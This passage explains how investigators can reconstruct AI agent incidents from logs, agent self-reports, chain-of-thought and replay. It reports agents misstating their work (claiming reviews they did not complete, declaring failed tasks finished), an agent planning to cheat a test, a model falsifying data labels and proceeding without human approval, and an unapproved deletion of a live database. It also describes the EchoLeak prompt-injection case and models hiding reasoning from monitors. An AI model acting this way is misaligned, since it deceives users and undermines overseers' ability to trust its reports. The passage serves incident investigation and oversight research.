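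Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. By hiding instructions in an email, an attacker could get the assistant to reveal confidential data. Public notices described what happened but left out the details needed to explain it. The model might have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it might have distinguished them and followed them anyway. These two failures could need different fixes. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, and any reasoning the model wrote down.

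Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers should keep for investigators who ask. The report should give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings and the tools involved, and it can include a redacted log. Developers should keep complete logs for the model and for each part of the harness, because a harness may pass on only part of what a tool returned. If the harness left out error messages from an agent's code, the agent's claim that it saw no errors could be true, and only the logs from both sides of the harness would show why.

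Public reports rarely go into this much detail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems, including the Replit deletion. In 92 of them, a system failed without any attacker provoking it. The researchers wanted to compare how much power the agents' tools had, but too few sources gave this information for them to include it in their analysis. They required a source and a supporting quotation for every event, but this doesn't independently confirm that the source was right.

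### What agent logs usually leave out

Companies may lack some records that an investigator would want, because many logging systems don't collect them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of how to record and analyse agents' runs. It found that logging systems commonly store the inputs and results of model and tool calls, and data such as times and token counts. Fewer systems store reasoning, permissions or the links between agents that work together.

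Missing permission data would be a serious gap in the deletion case. The log shows that the user did not approve the deletion, but it does not show who gave the account *agent-7* permission to delete live data, or whether anyone had meant to limit that permission. If the agent claimed that it "had access", the claim would be true, but the company would still need to find out why it had access.

Missing links between agents cause a different problem. Suppose the first agent had handed the clean-up to a second one with an order to delete the database. The second agent could truthfully report that it had followed instructions, and its log would confirm this. To find out whether the order went beyond the user's request, an investigator would have to trace it back to the first agent and then to the user's message. Wang and colleagues point out that this requires a record of how the agents were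 connected as well as logs of what each one did.

Most of the logging systems in the survey run inside the agent's software. They can easily attach each entry to the right session and step, but a bug in that software may also affect the log. Fewer systems run outside it. One of these, AgentSight, monitors the agent's traffic with the model and its effects on the operating system without relying on the agent's code. Another uses a gateway that agents must go through to reach outside services.

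Logs kept outside the agent's software can catch actions that the software never recorded, and they are less likely to contain the same errors as the agent's own log. But they usually contain less information about the task, so someone has to work out which agent and step each entry belongs to. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combined outside logs with the agent's own. Their survey covers research designs and excludes most industrial documentation, so it does not show how often companies that sell or use agents keep such logs.

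## Does a model's own explanation add anything to its log?

Besides the agent's report on the deleted database, investigators may have the reasoning it wrote before each action, recorded in the transcript. They can also still question the model. Air accident investigators have similar material in cockpit speech, the crew's written reports and interviews, but each comparison is imperfect.

| What the model wrote | Human equivalent | What they have in common | Where the comparison fails |
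|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, during the run | Cockpit speech | Both date from before anyone knew the outcome | The model takes its own reasoning back in as input, so the text can change what it does next |
| Final report | Crew's written report | Both leave things out and can flatter the writer | A pilot remembers things that no recorder stored, while the agent has only the text in its input |
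| Answers to later questions | Interview | Both depend on the wording of the question | A witness was there, while the model starts afresh from the transcript and the question |

A human witness can give only one first interview, so the order of the interview matters a great deal. Investigators can ask a model the same question a hundred times, each time without its earlier answers in the input, but this doesn't give the model a memory of the run.

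### The independence argument

A model that answers questions about its own transcript is like the witness who had already seen the recorder data. Its answer is useful as evidence only for what it adds to the transcript.

Suppose the investigators ask the agent whether the deletion went through. The transcript contains the delete call and the message that the database had not responded within 30 seconds. Given that text, the model might answer "it failed" 80% of the time. The answer depends on the input, the random draw and the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine its probabilities. What the database did after the harness stopped waiting affects none of these. The model would therefore answer "it failed" 80% of the time whether or not the data was deleted, so the likelihood ratio is 80/80, or 1.

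Ten matching answers from the model are no stronger evidence than a single answer, because ten likelihood ratios of 1 still multiply to 1. They show only that the model interprets the transcript consistently.

The argument assumes that the investigator has the whole transcript. An investigator who has lost it, or never received the tool outputs, can learn something from the agent's answer, much as they could from someone's notes on a missing recording.

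It also assumes that the agent doesn't gather new evidence before answering. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent added code and told the user that this ensured the database tables would exist. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and complained. The agent then went back to its code and found that the code was discarding every instruction to the database, because each block of instructions began with a comment. This second explanation was useful, but the evidence for it was the code, which anyone could check.

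Without a transcript of the earlier session, a model in a new conversation has only the question, unless the harness saved notes. The question "Why did you ignore the ban on deletions?" implies that there was a ban and that the model broke it, which is enough for the model to write a fluent apology even if the episode never happened.

### Can a model report on its own workings?

The independence argument has a gap, because the transcript does not contain the weights. Suppose the agent claims that it would have deleted the database even if the user had never written "go ahead". This is a claim about how the model tends to behave, and the same weights produced both the claim and the deletion. If models have some access to their own tendencies, investigators could learn something from the claim that they can't get from the transcript.

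*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets conditions for counting a model's description of its internal state as introspection. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This dependence must also be internal. If the model could have worked out the description by reading its earlier outputs, it has not shown introspection, and the description adds nothing to the transcript for an investigator. The model should also represent the fact that it is in the state, as well as being in it, but the experiments test this only indirectly.

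The experiments change a model's *activations*, the numerical values it computes while processing text. Lindsey subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt written in capital letters, which left a pattern associated with capitals. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

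Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best place and strength. Other models did worse. Lindsey warns that the models still usually fail, and that even in a successful trial the model may have made up the rest of its description.

Another of these experiments is closer to an accident interview. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's response, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally answered that it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model answered that it had meant to write it. The answer depended partly on internal values that nobody could read from the transcript, which is evidence against the strictest version of the independence argument. The model's claim of intent was also false,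 because Lindsey had planted both the word and the apparent intention.

The wording of the input can affect a model's report more than the injection does. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model reported them only 0.3% of the time. When the input included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported them 39.9% of the time, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Signs of the injection were visible inside the model even when it denied one, but they weakened in its last layers.

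Without the document, the model's denial was almost no evidence that nothing had been injected, because it denied 99.7% of real injections. With the document it still denied about 60% of them, so a denial had a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.6 if false alarms were rare. The model also had trouble naming the concept. Its answers conveyed 1.05 bits of information, compared with the 3.17 bits it would have conveyed by always picking the right one of nine equally likely concepts.

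The reliability of a model's self-reports also varies with the subject. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested detection of 500 injected concepts and found a rate of at least 32% for 242 of them and lower for the rest. It credits a model with introspection only if the model reports an injection more often when there is one than when there isn't. Investigators could apply the same standard to any self-description, because a model that admits to everything will also admit to what it did, and a correct admission alone is therefore not evidence of introspection.

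These results give some reason not to dismiss every later answer as worthless. But they concern patterns that researchers planted, and they don't show how often an agent correctly explains why it deleted a file. Lindsey also cites earlier studies in which models could partly predict their own behaviour, which is closer to what an investigator needs.

An easy precaution is to give the same transcript to a different model and ask it to explain the first model's action. If the two explanations match, the first model could have got its explanation from the transcript alone.

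### How often do agents misreport their work?

A model's final report is easier to test than its description of its internal states, because researchers can compare the report with the record of the run. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of truthfulness in a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites this investigation as evidence that agents claim actions they never took. According to the paper, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful.

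Smyth and colleagues then measured the problem in newer models. They asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a software team's backlog, and report how they had done it. The files fitted into each model's input, and nobody sabotaged the tools. The researchers counted a file as touched if a tool had returned even one line found only in that file. They also planted defects for the agents to find.

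| Result of the run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32% |
| Missed some files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Missed some files and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Missed some files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents missed at least one file in 774 of the 1,140 runs (68%), and in 409 of those (53%) they claimed a complete review. Even if every agent that touched all the files also claimed a complete review, the claim would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.9, and only 366 of the 775 claims (47%) would be true.

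The researchers designed these tasks to demand thorough reading and shaped them partly by trying them on Claude Opus, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Rates also vary between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra, in tests that OpenAI chose to provoke such behaviour. Smyth and colleagues tested Sol but not Astra, whose rate on their tasks could still be high even if it were a quarter of Sol's.

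Smyth and colleagues compared each report with the agent's own transcript, so their method can't catch a report that matches a misleading transcript. In an example from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return request to an online shop and received a forged success message. It then declared the job finished without checking the order's status.

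In the altered environments of that study, four of six text-based agents ended at least 99% of their runs by signalling completion, although 54–85% of those runs had failed. Their signal was therefore about as likely after a failure as after a success, which means it had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 signalled completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those runs had failed too.

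The most direct test of an agent's account is to look at the system it acted on. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents fail. One of them asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its local mail setup and then claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The reset had cut off Ash's own access to the account. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures occur and did not estimate how often.

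Reports also leave out most of what agents do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with the logged tool calls in thousands of real coding sessions and found that the reports referred to about one action in eleven. The study matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all the tests" would count as covering a single edit, and a good summary should omit routine steps anyway. Still, an action's absence from a report is very weak evidence that it didn't happen.

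Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans agents had announced beforehand. Reports were generally no closer to the plan than to the actual work, but they were closer to the plan when the work departed further from it. This is awkward for accident investigators, who are most interested in runs that did not go to plan.

Asking another model to check the reports may help, but its verdicts need checking too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then judged 99 claims by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that they considered unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Yang and colleagues did much better with a detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, that has to cite evidence from the record for each judgement. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports,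 about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

The detector also had a list of common faults to look for, drawn from 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, sometimes after making real changes and running checks that passed. The sample contains only errors that a user noticed, so it probably under-represents subtle ones.

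### Is reasoning from before the act better evidence?

A chain of thought has one clear advantage over a report, which is that the model wrote it before the accident, so it can't be an excuse for it. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a test of its abilities by skipping unit tests.

The reasoning can also contradict a later claim. According to the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks, where it often asked the user for permission to take certain actions but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, Astra had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. If such an agent later claimed that it had mistaken them for a person's approval, the investigator could point to the reasoning it wrote before acting.

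It is much less safe to infer that something didn't influence an answer because the explanation leaves it out. Researchers test this inference by adding a hint to the input, much as Hagar added a line of memory, and then checking whether the hint appears in the reasoning. Smyth and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) as one study of explanations that omit what drove an answer.

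Suppose a hint raises the share of one answer from 10% to 70%, so that at least 60 of every 70 such answers are due to it. If the reasoning mentions the hint in only 15 of those 70, at least 45 answers depended on the hint without mentioning it. A reader could not identify those 45 from the text, because the reasoning might look like a good argument for the answer.

Gizmodo noted that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. One reason is that developers can make it less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

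On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". *Monitorability* is how well an observer can infer what a model did, or what influenced it, from its reasoning or other output. To measure it, OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about Astra's behaviour. Depending on the test, the monitor received only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI then compared the monitor's answers with the known facts.

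The score is called g-mean². In its basic form, it is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Given only the reasoning, the monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the difference was because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes little or none. When the two models' reasoning was equally long, the gap largely closed in several tests, but not in a test with health questions. In that test, a patient's opinion in the input shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to argue for them independently of that opinion.

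In that test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. An investigator who read only the reasoning, assuming it was more revealing than the answer, could have missed the opinion's influence. On some impossible coding tasks, Astra's reasoning described a way around the rules as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol's more openly called it a bypass. OpenAI doesn't consider this wording proof of deliberate concealment.

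OpenAI added in its announcement that its findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was better at this than Sol. But the health and coding results came from tests with no such instruction, so they matter more for an ordinary accident. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That may mean fewer accidents, but it doesn't make Astra's reasoning any easier to use when investigating one.

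When a model's reasoning becomes less monitorable, an admission can still be useful evidence, but silence becomes weaker evidence of innocence. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut in 40% of the runs in which it takes one, and in 1% of the others. A mention has a likelihood ratio of 40, and silence has a ratio of 60/99, or about 0.6. If a newer model mentions the shortcut in only 10% of the runs in which it takes one, and still in 1% of the others, the ratio for a mention falls to 10, which an investigator can still put to good use. The ratio for silence rises to 90/99, or about 0.91, which is almost no evidence that the model avoided the shortcut.

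### Raw reasoning and summaries

The tests of Astra used its raw reasoning, which most users never see. Many products show a summary instead, so a user's saved copy may contain text that the model doing the work never wrote. The summary may also leave out an important remark, such as one saying that 38 tests had been skipped.

Public collections of agent sessions have the same problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found recorded reasoning in only 670 of 5,851 sessions. Half of the reasoning entries were about 40 characters or shorter, which suggests that they were summaries. A researcher who mistook them for the full chain of thought would wrongly conclude that the agents had hardly reasoned.

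Even professional evaluators may not get the raw text of a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, had access to Astra's reasoning for two of the three days of testing. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on how often suspicion of being tested appeared in their reasoning. An investigator should ask the provider which kind of reasoning it has supplied, and request the raw text if it still exists.

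### Using an explanation as a lead

An explanation is most useful when it names something that investigators can check. "The user approved it" is hard to check, so they should ask which message contained the approval, when it arrived and what it allowed. If the agent names a message, they can look it up. A missing message is also worth investigating, because either the agent or the harness may be at fault.

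Pressing the agent to repeat its answer is less useful. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

More honest models would help. In 2025 Anthropic compared ways of getting models to stop asserting things they believed to be false. Training on general examples against deception and using prompts that encourage honesty worked best. But honesty alone would not have prevented the agent's mistaken report that the deletion had failed.

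In the file-review tests, agents that admitted their work was incomplete had missed 77% of the planted defects, the worst result of any group, but their admissions gave users a reason to check the remaining files. An admission can also be wrong, so an investigator should compare it with the log like any other claim.

An explanation that nobody can confirm can also point to a useful repair. Suppose the agent that deleted the database explains that it took the missing response to mean the deletion had failed. Investigators can't verify that the model arrived at its report this way, but the logs show that the harness stopped waiting too soon. The company could then make the harness check the database's state before the agent reports on it, which would be worth doing whether or not the explanation was right.

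## Can an AI failure be replayed?

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 took off from New York's LaGuardia airport, flew into a flock of Canada geese and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The captain ditched the Airbus A320 in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Both pilots told investigators that they had been too far from any airport. The recorders showed the aircraft's height, speed and position, but they couldn't show whether it would have reached a runway, because the pilots didn't attempt to fly to one.

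To find out, the NTSB replayed the flight in simulators in Toulouse that April. It matched the wind, weight and flight path as closely as it could up to the loss of thrust, and then had pilots turn back at once. It discarded five of the 20 runs for poor data or simulator faults. The pilots landed in eight of the other 15 (53%). They succeeded in five of seven attempts on one LaGuardia runway, two of six on another, and one of two at Teterboro in New Jersey.

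These results are weaker evidence against the crew than they seem, because the simulator pilots had been fully briefed and knew they had to turn immediately. The real captain took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike. His first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, because he didn't know how badly damaged they were. The NTSB reported one run that included a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and choosing what to do, and that attempt to reach LaGuardia failed.

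One failure is weak evidence, since two of the seven immediate attempts on the same runway had also failed. The rate of descent is stronger evidence. According to the crew's checklist, an A320 without engines loses about 1,600 feet a minute, or about 930 feet in 35 seconds, and flight 1549 never climbed above about 3,060 feet. The captain also said that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he fell short. A simulator pilot doesn't face that risk. The NTSB concluded that ditching had offered the best chance of survival.

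The runs with an immediate turn tested what the aircraft could do, and only the delayed run tested what a crew could have done. Replays can also show whether an actor did unusually badly. Flight 1549 came down on the water at an angle of 3.4 degrees, much steeper than the half a degree that pilots aimed for in the simulator. But in 11 of 12 usable attempts, those pilots came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot using a special technique did better, so the steep angle doesn't show that the crew flew poorly.

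Unlike a pilot, an AI model can be put back in the situation before an accident, because it doesn't remember the outcome unless someone includes it in the input. But hindsight can still affect the replay. An investigator might make the user's vague request clearer, or the harness might add a saved note about the accident. A newer version of the model might also have been trained on news reports about the accident.

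### Three kinds of replay

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes three replay modes, called narrate, mock and live, which differ in how much of the original system runs again. The table applies them to the invented case of the agent that deleted a customer database.

| Kind of replay | What runs again | A claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
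| Playing back the record (narrate) | Nothing | "The user approved the deletion before I made it" | What the model would have done with a different input |
| Re-running the model on recorded tool outputs (mock) | The model | "I would have asked first if the user had been clearer" | What a tool would have returned to a new request |
| Re-running everything (live) | The model, the harness and the outside systems | "A deletion can take longer than the harness waits" | Whether the systems have changed since the accident |

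Playing back the record is safe and takes little effort, and it is enough to check most claims about what happened and in what order. It can't show what would have happened under different conditions.

To replay an AI failure, an investigator can give the model the recorded input and tool outputs and let it write its own next step. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that investigates why users can't connect to a database. It finds that one of three servers isn't accepting connections, changes its plan and traces the problem to a lack of memory. In a mock replay, a newer model receives the same tool outputs, and the software checks whether it reaches the same conclusions. Vispute and Kadam designed this to test updates on old cases, and have planned an evaluation but not yet reported one. An accident investigator would usually keep the same model and change one message.

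A recording contains tool outputs only for the requests that the original agent made. If the model queries a database for the number of customers during the replay, and the original agent never did, there is no recorded response. The investigator then has to stop the replay or invent a response. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes recording software for agents that stops by default if a request has no recorded response or if a recorded response remains unused.

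The same problem limits any test of Uber's claim about its revised software. The sensor data from Tempe were recorded by a car that kept going, so once the revised software brakes, they no longer match what the car's sensors would have recorded. Investigators would need a simulation to find out whether the car would have stopped in time.

Replay methods with similar names can also work differently. NovaFabric's "mocked" replay takes both the model's replies and the tool outputs from the record, so it re-runs the harness but not the model. It can't show what the model might have done differently, but it could help with a case like Dwyer's, where he suspected that the harness had labelled the model's own words as his.

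A live re-run of the deletion could delete the database again, so the investigator should use a copy. NovaFabric sorts tool calls by what they might change and blocks those the operator hasn't permitted. Vispute and Kadam suggest live replay mainly for checking that a repair worked. In the deletion case, a run on a restored copy could show whether the harness still stops waiting too soon.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

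The simplest reason is the random draw of each token, which an investigator can repeat if the log contains the seed.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that is meant to remove chance from its choice of words. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

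All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the difference hardly matters to a reader, but it changed the input for every later token. The answers kept splitting after that, and another run would have had at most about an 8% chance of reproducing any particular answer word for word. Investigators should therefore count how often the model repeats the harmful action rather than expect the same text. A short tool call may be much easier to reproduce than a thousand-token essay.

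The variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends up with 1,000. If it first adds them in pairs, it gets 1,000 and 8, and rounds their sum of 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks first.

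The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. When there is only one request, the chip may divide a sum between several processors to keep them all in use, then combine the partial results. When there are many, each processor can do a whole sum alone. The same request may therefore be processed by the equivalent of adding in pairs when the server is quiet and adding from left to right when it is busy.

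Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server can give exactly the same results whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. But an investigator who has one user's transcript doesn't know which other requests were in the batch, and could rarely recreate them.

Some models also send each token through only a few of their specialised parts, and the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. Different chips and software versions add more variation. All of this can happen without any change to the model.

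The model may also have changed while keeping the same name, and one name can cover several companies' services. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that all offered the model Kimi K2. Some of their versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore treats re-running an old prompt on a hosted model as a new experiment and doesn't promise an exact replay.

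### Making the output repeatable

Engineers can stop other users' requests from affecting an answer by having the system add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman in Thinking Machines Lab's test were identical. But in a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some optimisation.

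Other developers soon made deterministic inference faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's optimised version. SGLang also let users set a seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable at temperatures above zero.

Measurements from 2026 show that making answers repeatable can still slow a server considerably. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch of 11 to use the slower method, and the server's output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with larger models.

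Both papers propose faster methods. LLM-42 generates text quickly, checks it from time to time with a fixed order of addition, and goes back if the check fails. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that the order of addition doesn't change. Their method produced 15–324% more output than the older repeatable method. In one measurement, a step took 33 milliseconds, compared with 88 for the older method, but this was still slower than the 19 milliseconds on an ordinary server.

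Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical argument that their outputs are repeatable, but they tested it on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output each. The Feynman answers didn't diverge until token 103, though the test was stricter than that comparison suggests because it also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly. Their guarantee doesn't cover changes to the hardware, the software version or how the model is divided between chips. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixing the arithmetic doesn't guarantee repeatable outputs if the server's scheduling or its store of earlier calculations changes the inputs to that arithmetic.

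*LLM-42* suggests that the overhead may be why companies mostly use repeatable serving for debugging and verification, so an investigator should expect that the agent ran on an ordinary server. Switching to repeatable serving after the accident doesn't recover the original output. If that output was like one of the eight "New York City" answers, the repeatable server might write "Queens" every time, and running it again would add no information.

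### How many re-runs are enough?

If a failure has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, then

probability of at least one failure in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that has a 0.5% probability of occurring in each run has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 200 runs. In the other 37% of cases, the investigator will see no failures and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't behave that way.

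If 300 runs produce no failure, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a failure that occurs in 1% of runs would be absent from all 300 only about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is about 3 divided by n.

A failure rate below 1% can still lead to accidents, because companies may run the same agent many thousands of times. Suppose an agent does 100,000 jobs a year and deletes the wrong database in one job out of 20,000. It would cause five accidents a year on average. But 300 re-runs would have only a 1.5% chance of reproducing the deletion, and an investigator would need about 60,000 re-runs for a 95% chance.

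A failed reproduction therefore doesn't refute the log. Suppose a company claims that the log is a forgery and that its agent would never delete a database. If the agent actually deletes the database in 0.5% of runs, the chance of seeing no deletions in 200 runs is 37%. If the company is right, the chance is 100%. Seeing no deletions therefore favors the company's claim by a factor of only about 2.7, and the database server's own record of the deletion would easily outweigh that. A successful reproduction doesn't authenticate the log either. It shows that the model can make this mistake, but someone could still have forged the log.

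Investigators can save a lot of work by starting the replay shortly before the accident. If they give the model the transcript up to the user's "go ahead", the chance of a deletion in the next step might be 10%, and there would be only about a 4% chance that 30 re-runs produced no deletion. But that 10% applies only to jobs that reach that point, which most would never do.

The same method can test an explanation. Suppose the model deletes the database in 40 of 100 re-runs with the recorded "go ahead", and in 2 of 100 when the investigator replaces it with "only rename the files". That is good evidence that the vague reply contributed to the deletion. Hagar recommends running the versions in random order, so that a change to the provider's model during the experiment is less likely to affect only one of them.

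All these calculations are valid only if the re-runs resemble the original run. If the agent failed because of a server fault that the provider has since repaired, even a million clean re-runs won't show that the accident didn't happen.

### Scoring the recorded output

Investigators can give a model the recorded input and output together and calculate how probable each recorded token was at the point where it appeared, without having the model generate the output again. The model can process all the tokens at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast as generating them.

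The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the input and the tokens before it. Such products become tiny. A perfectly ordinary output of 200 tokens with a probability of 50% each has a probability of about 6 in 10⁶¹, so nobody could expect to reproduce it by chance. It is easier to add natural logarithms:

log probability of the output = sum of the log probabilities of its tokens

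A single total means little, but the difference between two totals is very useful. Suppose the agent that deleted the database claims that its system prompt contained no ban on deletions. The company has a prompt on file with the ban, but there was also an older version without it, which a server might have used by mistake. An investigator can score the recorded output once with each prompt. These figures are invented:

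| Part of the recorded output | Log probability with the ban | Log probability without the ban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening remark about the clean-up | −14.2 | −13.9 | 0.3 |
| Call to delete instead of a question | −9.6 | −1.8 | 7.8 |
| Name of the database | −2.1 | −1.9 | 0.2 |
| Closing remark that doesn't mention permission | −22.3 | −17.6 | 4.7 |
| Total | −48.2 | −35.2 | 13.0 |

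A gap of 13 natural-log units is a likelihood ratio of e¹³, or about 440,000 to 1, in favour of the prompt without the ban. If a server uses the old prompt in one run out of 10,000, the odds are about 44 to 1 that it did so in this run. The tokens don't need to be independent, because each token's probability is calculated given the earlier tokens.

The prior odds have to describe runs in general. An investigator who starts with higher odds because the agent deleted something has already used the deletion as evidence, so they should leave out the second row. The gap then falls to 5.2 and the ratio to about 180 to 1.

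The calculation also requires the same model weights and the rest of the original input. If the record contains only a summary of the model's chain of thought, the scores could be badly wrong, because the reply depended on the missing text. The investigator also has to apply the logged sampling settings, since the temperature changes the probabilities. Anyone with suitable hardware can do all this for a model with published weights, but often only the provider can do it for a hosted model.

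The ratio compares only the two prompts the investigator tried, and a third might fit the output better than either. The investigator can check this by generating a few hundred new outputs with the preferred prompt and scoring them the same way. If they typically score around −35, the recorded output looks normal for that prompt. If nearly all of them score above −20, something is probably still missing from the input.

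Rounding differences also affect the scores, so repeating the calculation on another server is a useful check. If the gap moves from 13.0 to 12.8, the conclusion still holds. A gap of only 0.3 would have been weak evidence even before the repeat.

### Checking a token against its random seed

Karvonen and colleagues developed a more precise check for a related problem, verifying that a provider ran the model it advertised. Many servers choose each token by adding a random amount, determined by a seed, to every candidate token's score and taking the highest total. Someone who has the seed, the model and the recorded text can therefore work out which token should have been chosen at each step.

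This could expose a fault like the one that made some of Anthropic's servers lose the most likely token. Take the model that gave "staging" a probability of 90% and "production" 6%, but whose log contains "production". Without the seed, this looks like an unlikely but possible draw. At temperature one, those probabilities put the score for "staging" 2.7 points ahead. If the seed adds 0.3 to the score for "staging" and 1.1 to the score for "production", "staging" should still have won by 1.9 points. Ordinary rounding is very unlikely to overturn a lead that large, so the investigator should suspect the server, the logged settings or the log itself.

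In experiments with this method, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly even though the calculations were not perfectly repeatable. The check returns to the recorded text after every token, so an early difference doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens. This matters for long outputs, because if 2% of tokens differed at random, only about 13% of 100-token outputs would match completely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) takes a similar approach and calculates how likely a fixed seed is to produce each token, allowing for legitimate rounding differences.

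Some faults only show up across many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 300 tokens to detect that a provider had stored the model's weights with much less precision than advertised, and smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000. A call to delete a database might contain only 40 tokens, so the investigator would need other outputs from the same server at around the same time. The method also missed some of the smallest changes with the most varied of their three models when they allowed for differences between types of chip.

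Without a seed, checking log probabilities alone is a reasonable substitute, but it takes five to ten times as many tokens to detect some faults. It is also easier to evade. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a degraded model until its average score matched that of the proper one, detection based on log probabilities did little better than chance, while the check with the seed still worked.

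A short output would be easier to check if the provider had stored a compressed *fingerprint* of the model's internal values during the run. Karvonen and colleagues could detect the less precise weights from the fingerprints of just two tokens. But a matching fingerprint only shows that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A dishonest provider could invent an output, run the model over it and store the resulting fingerprints.

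## What did investigators learn from the records of the Hugging Face incident?

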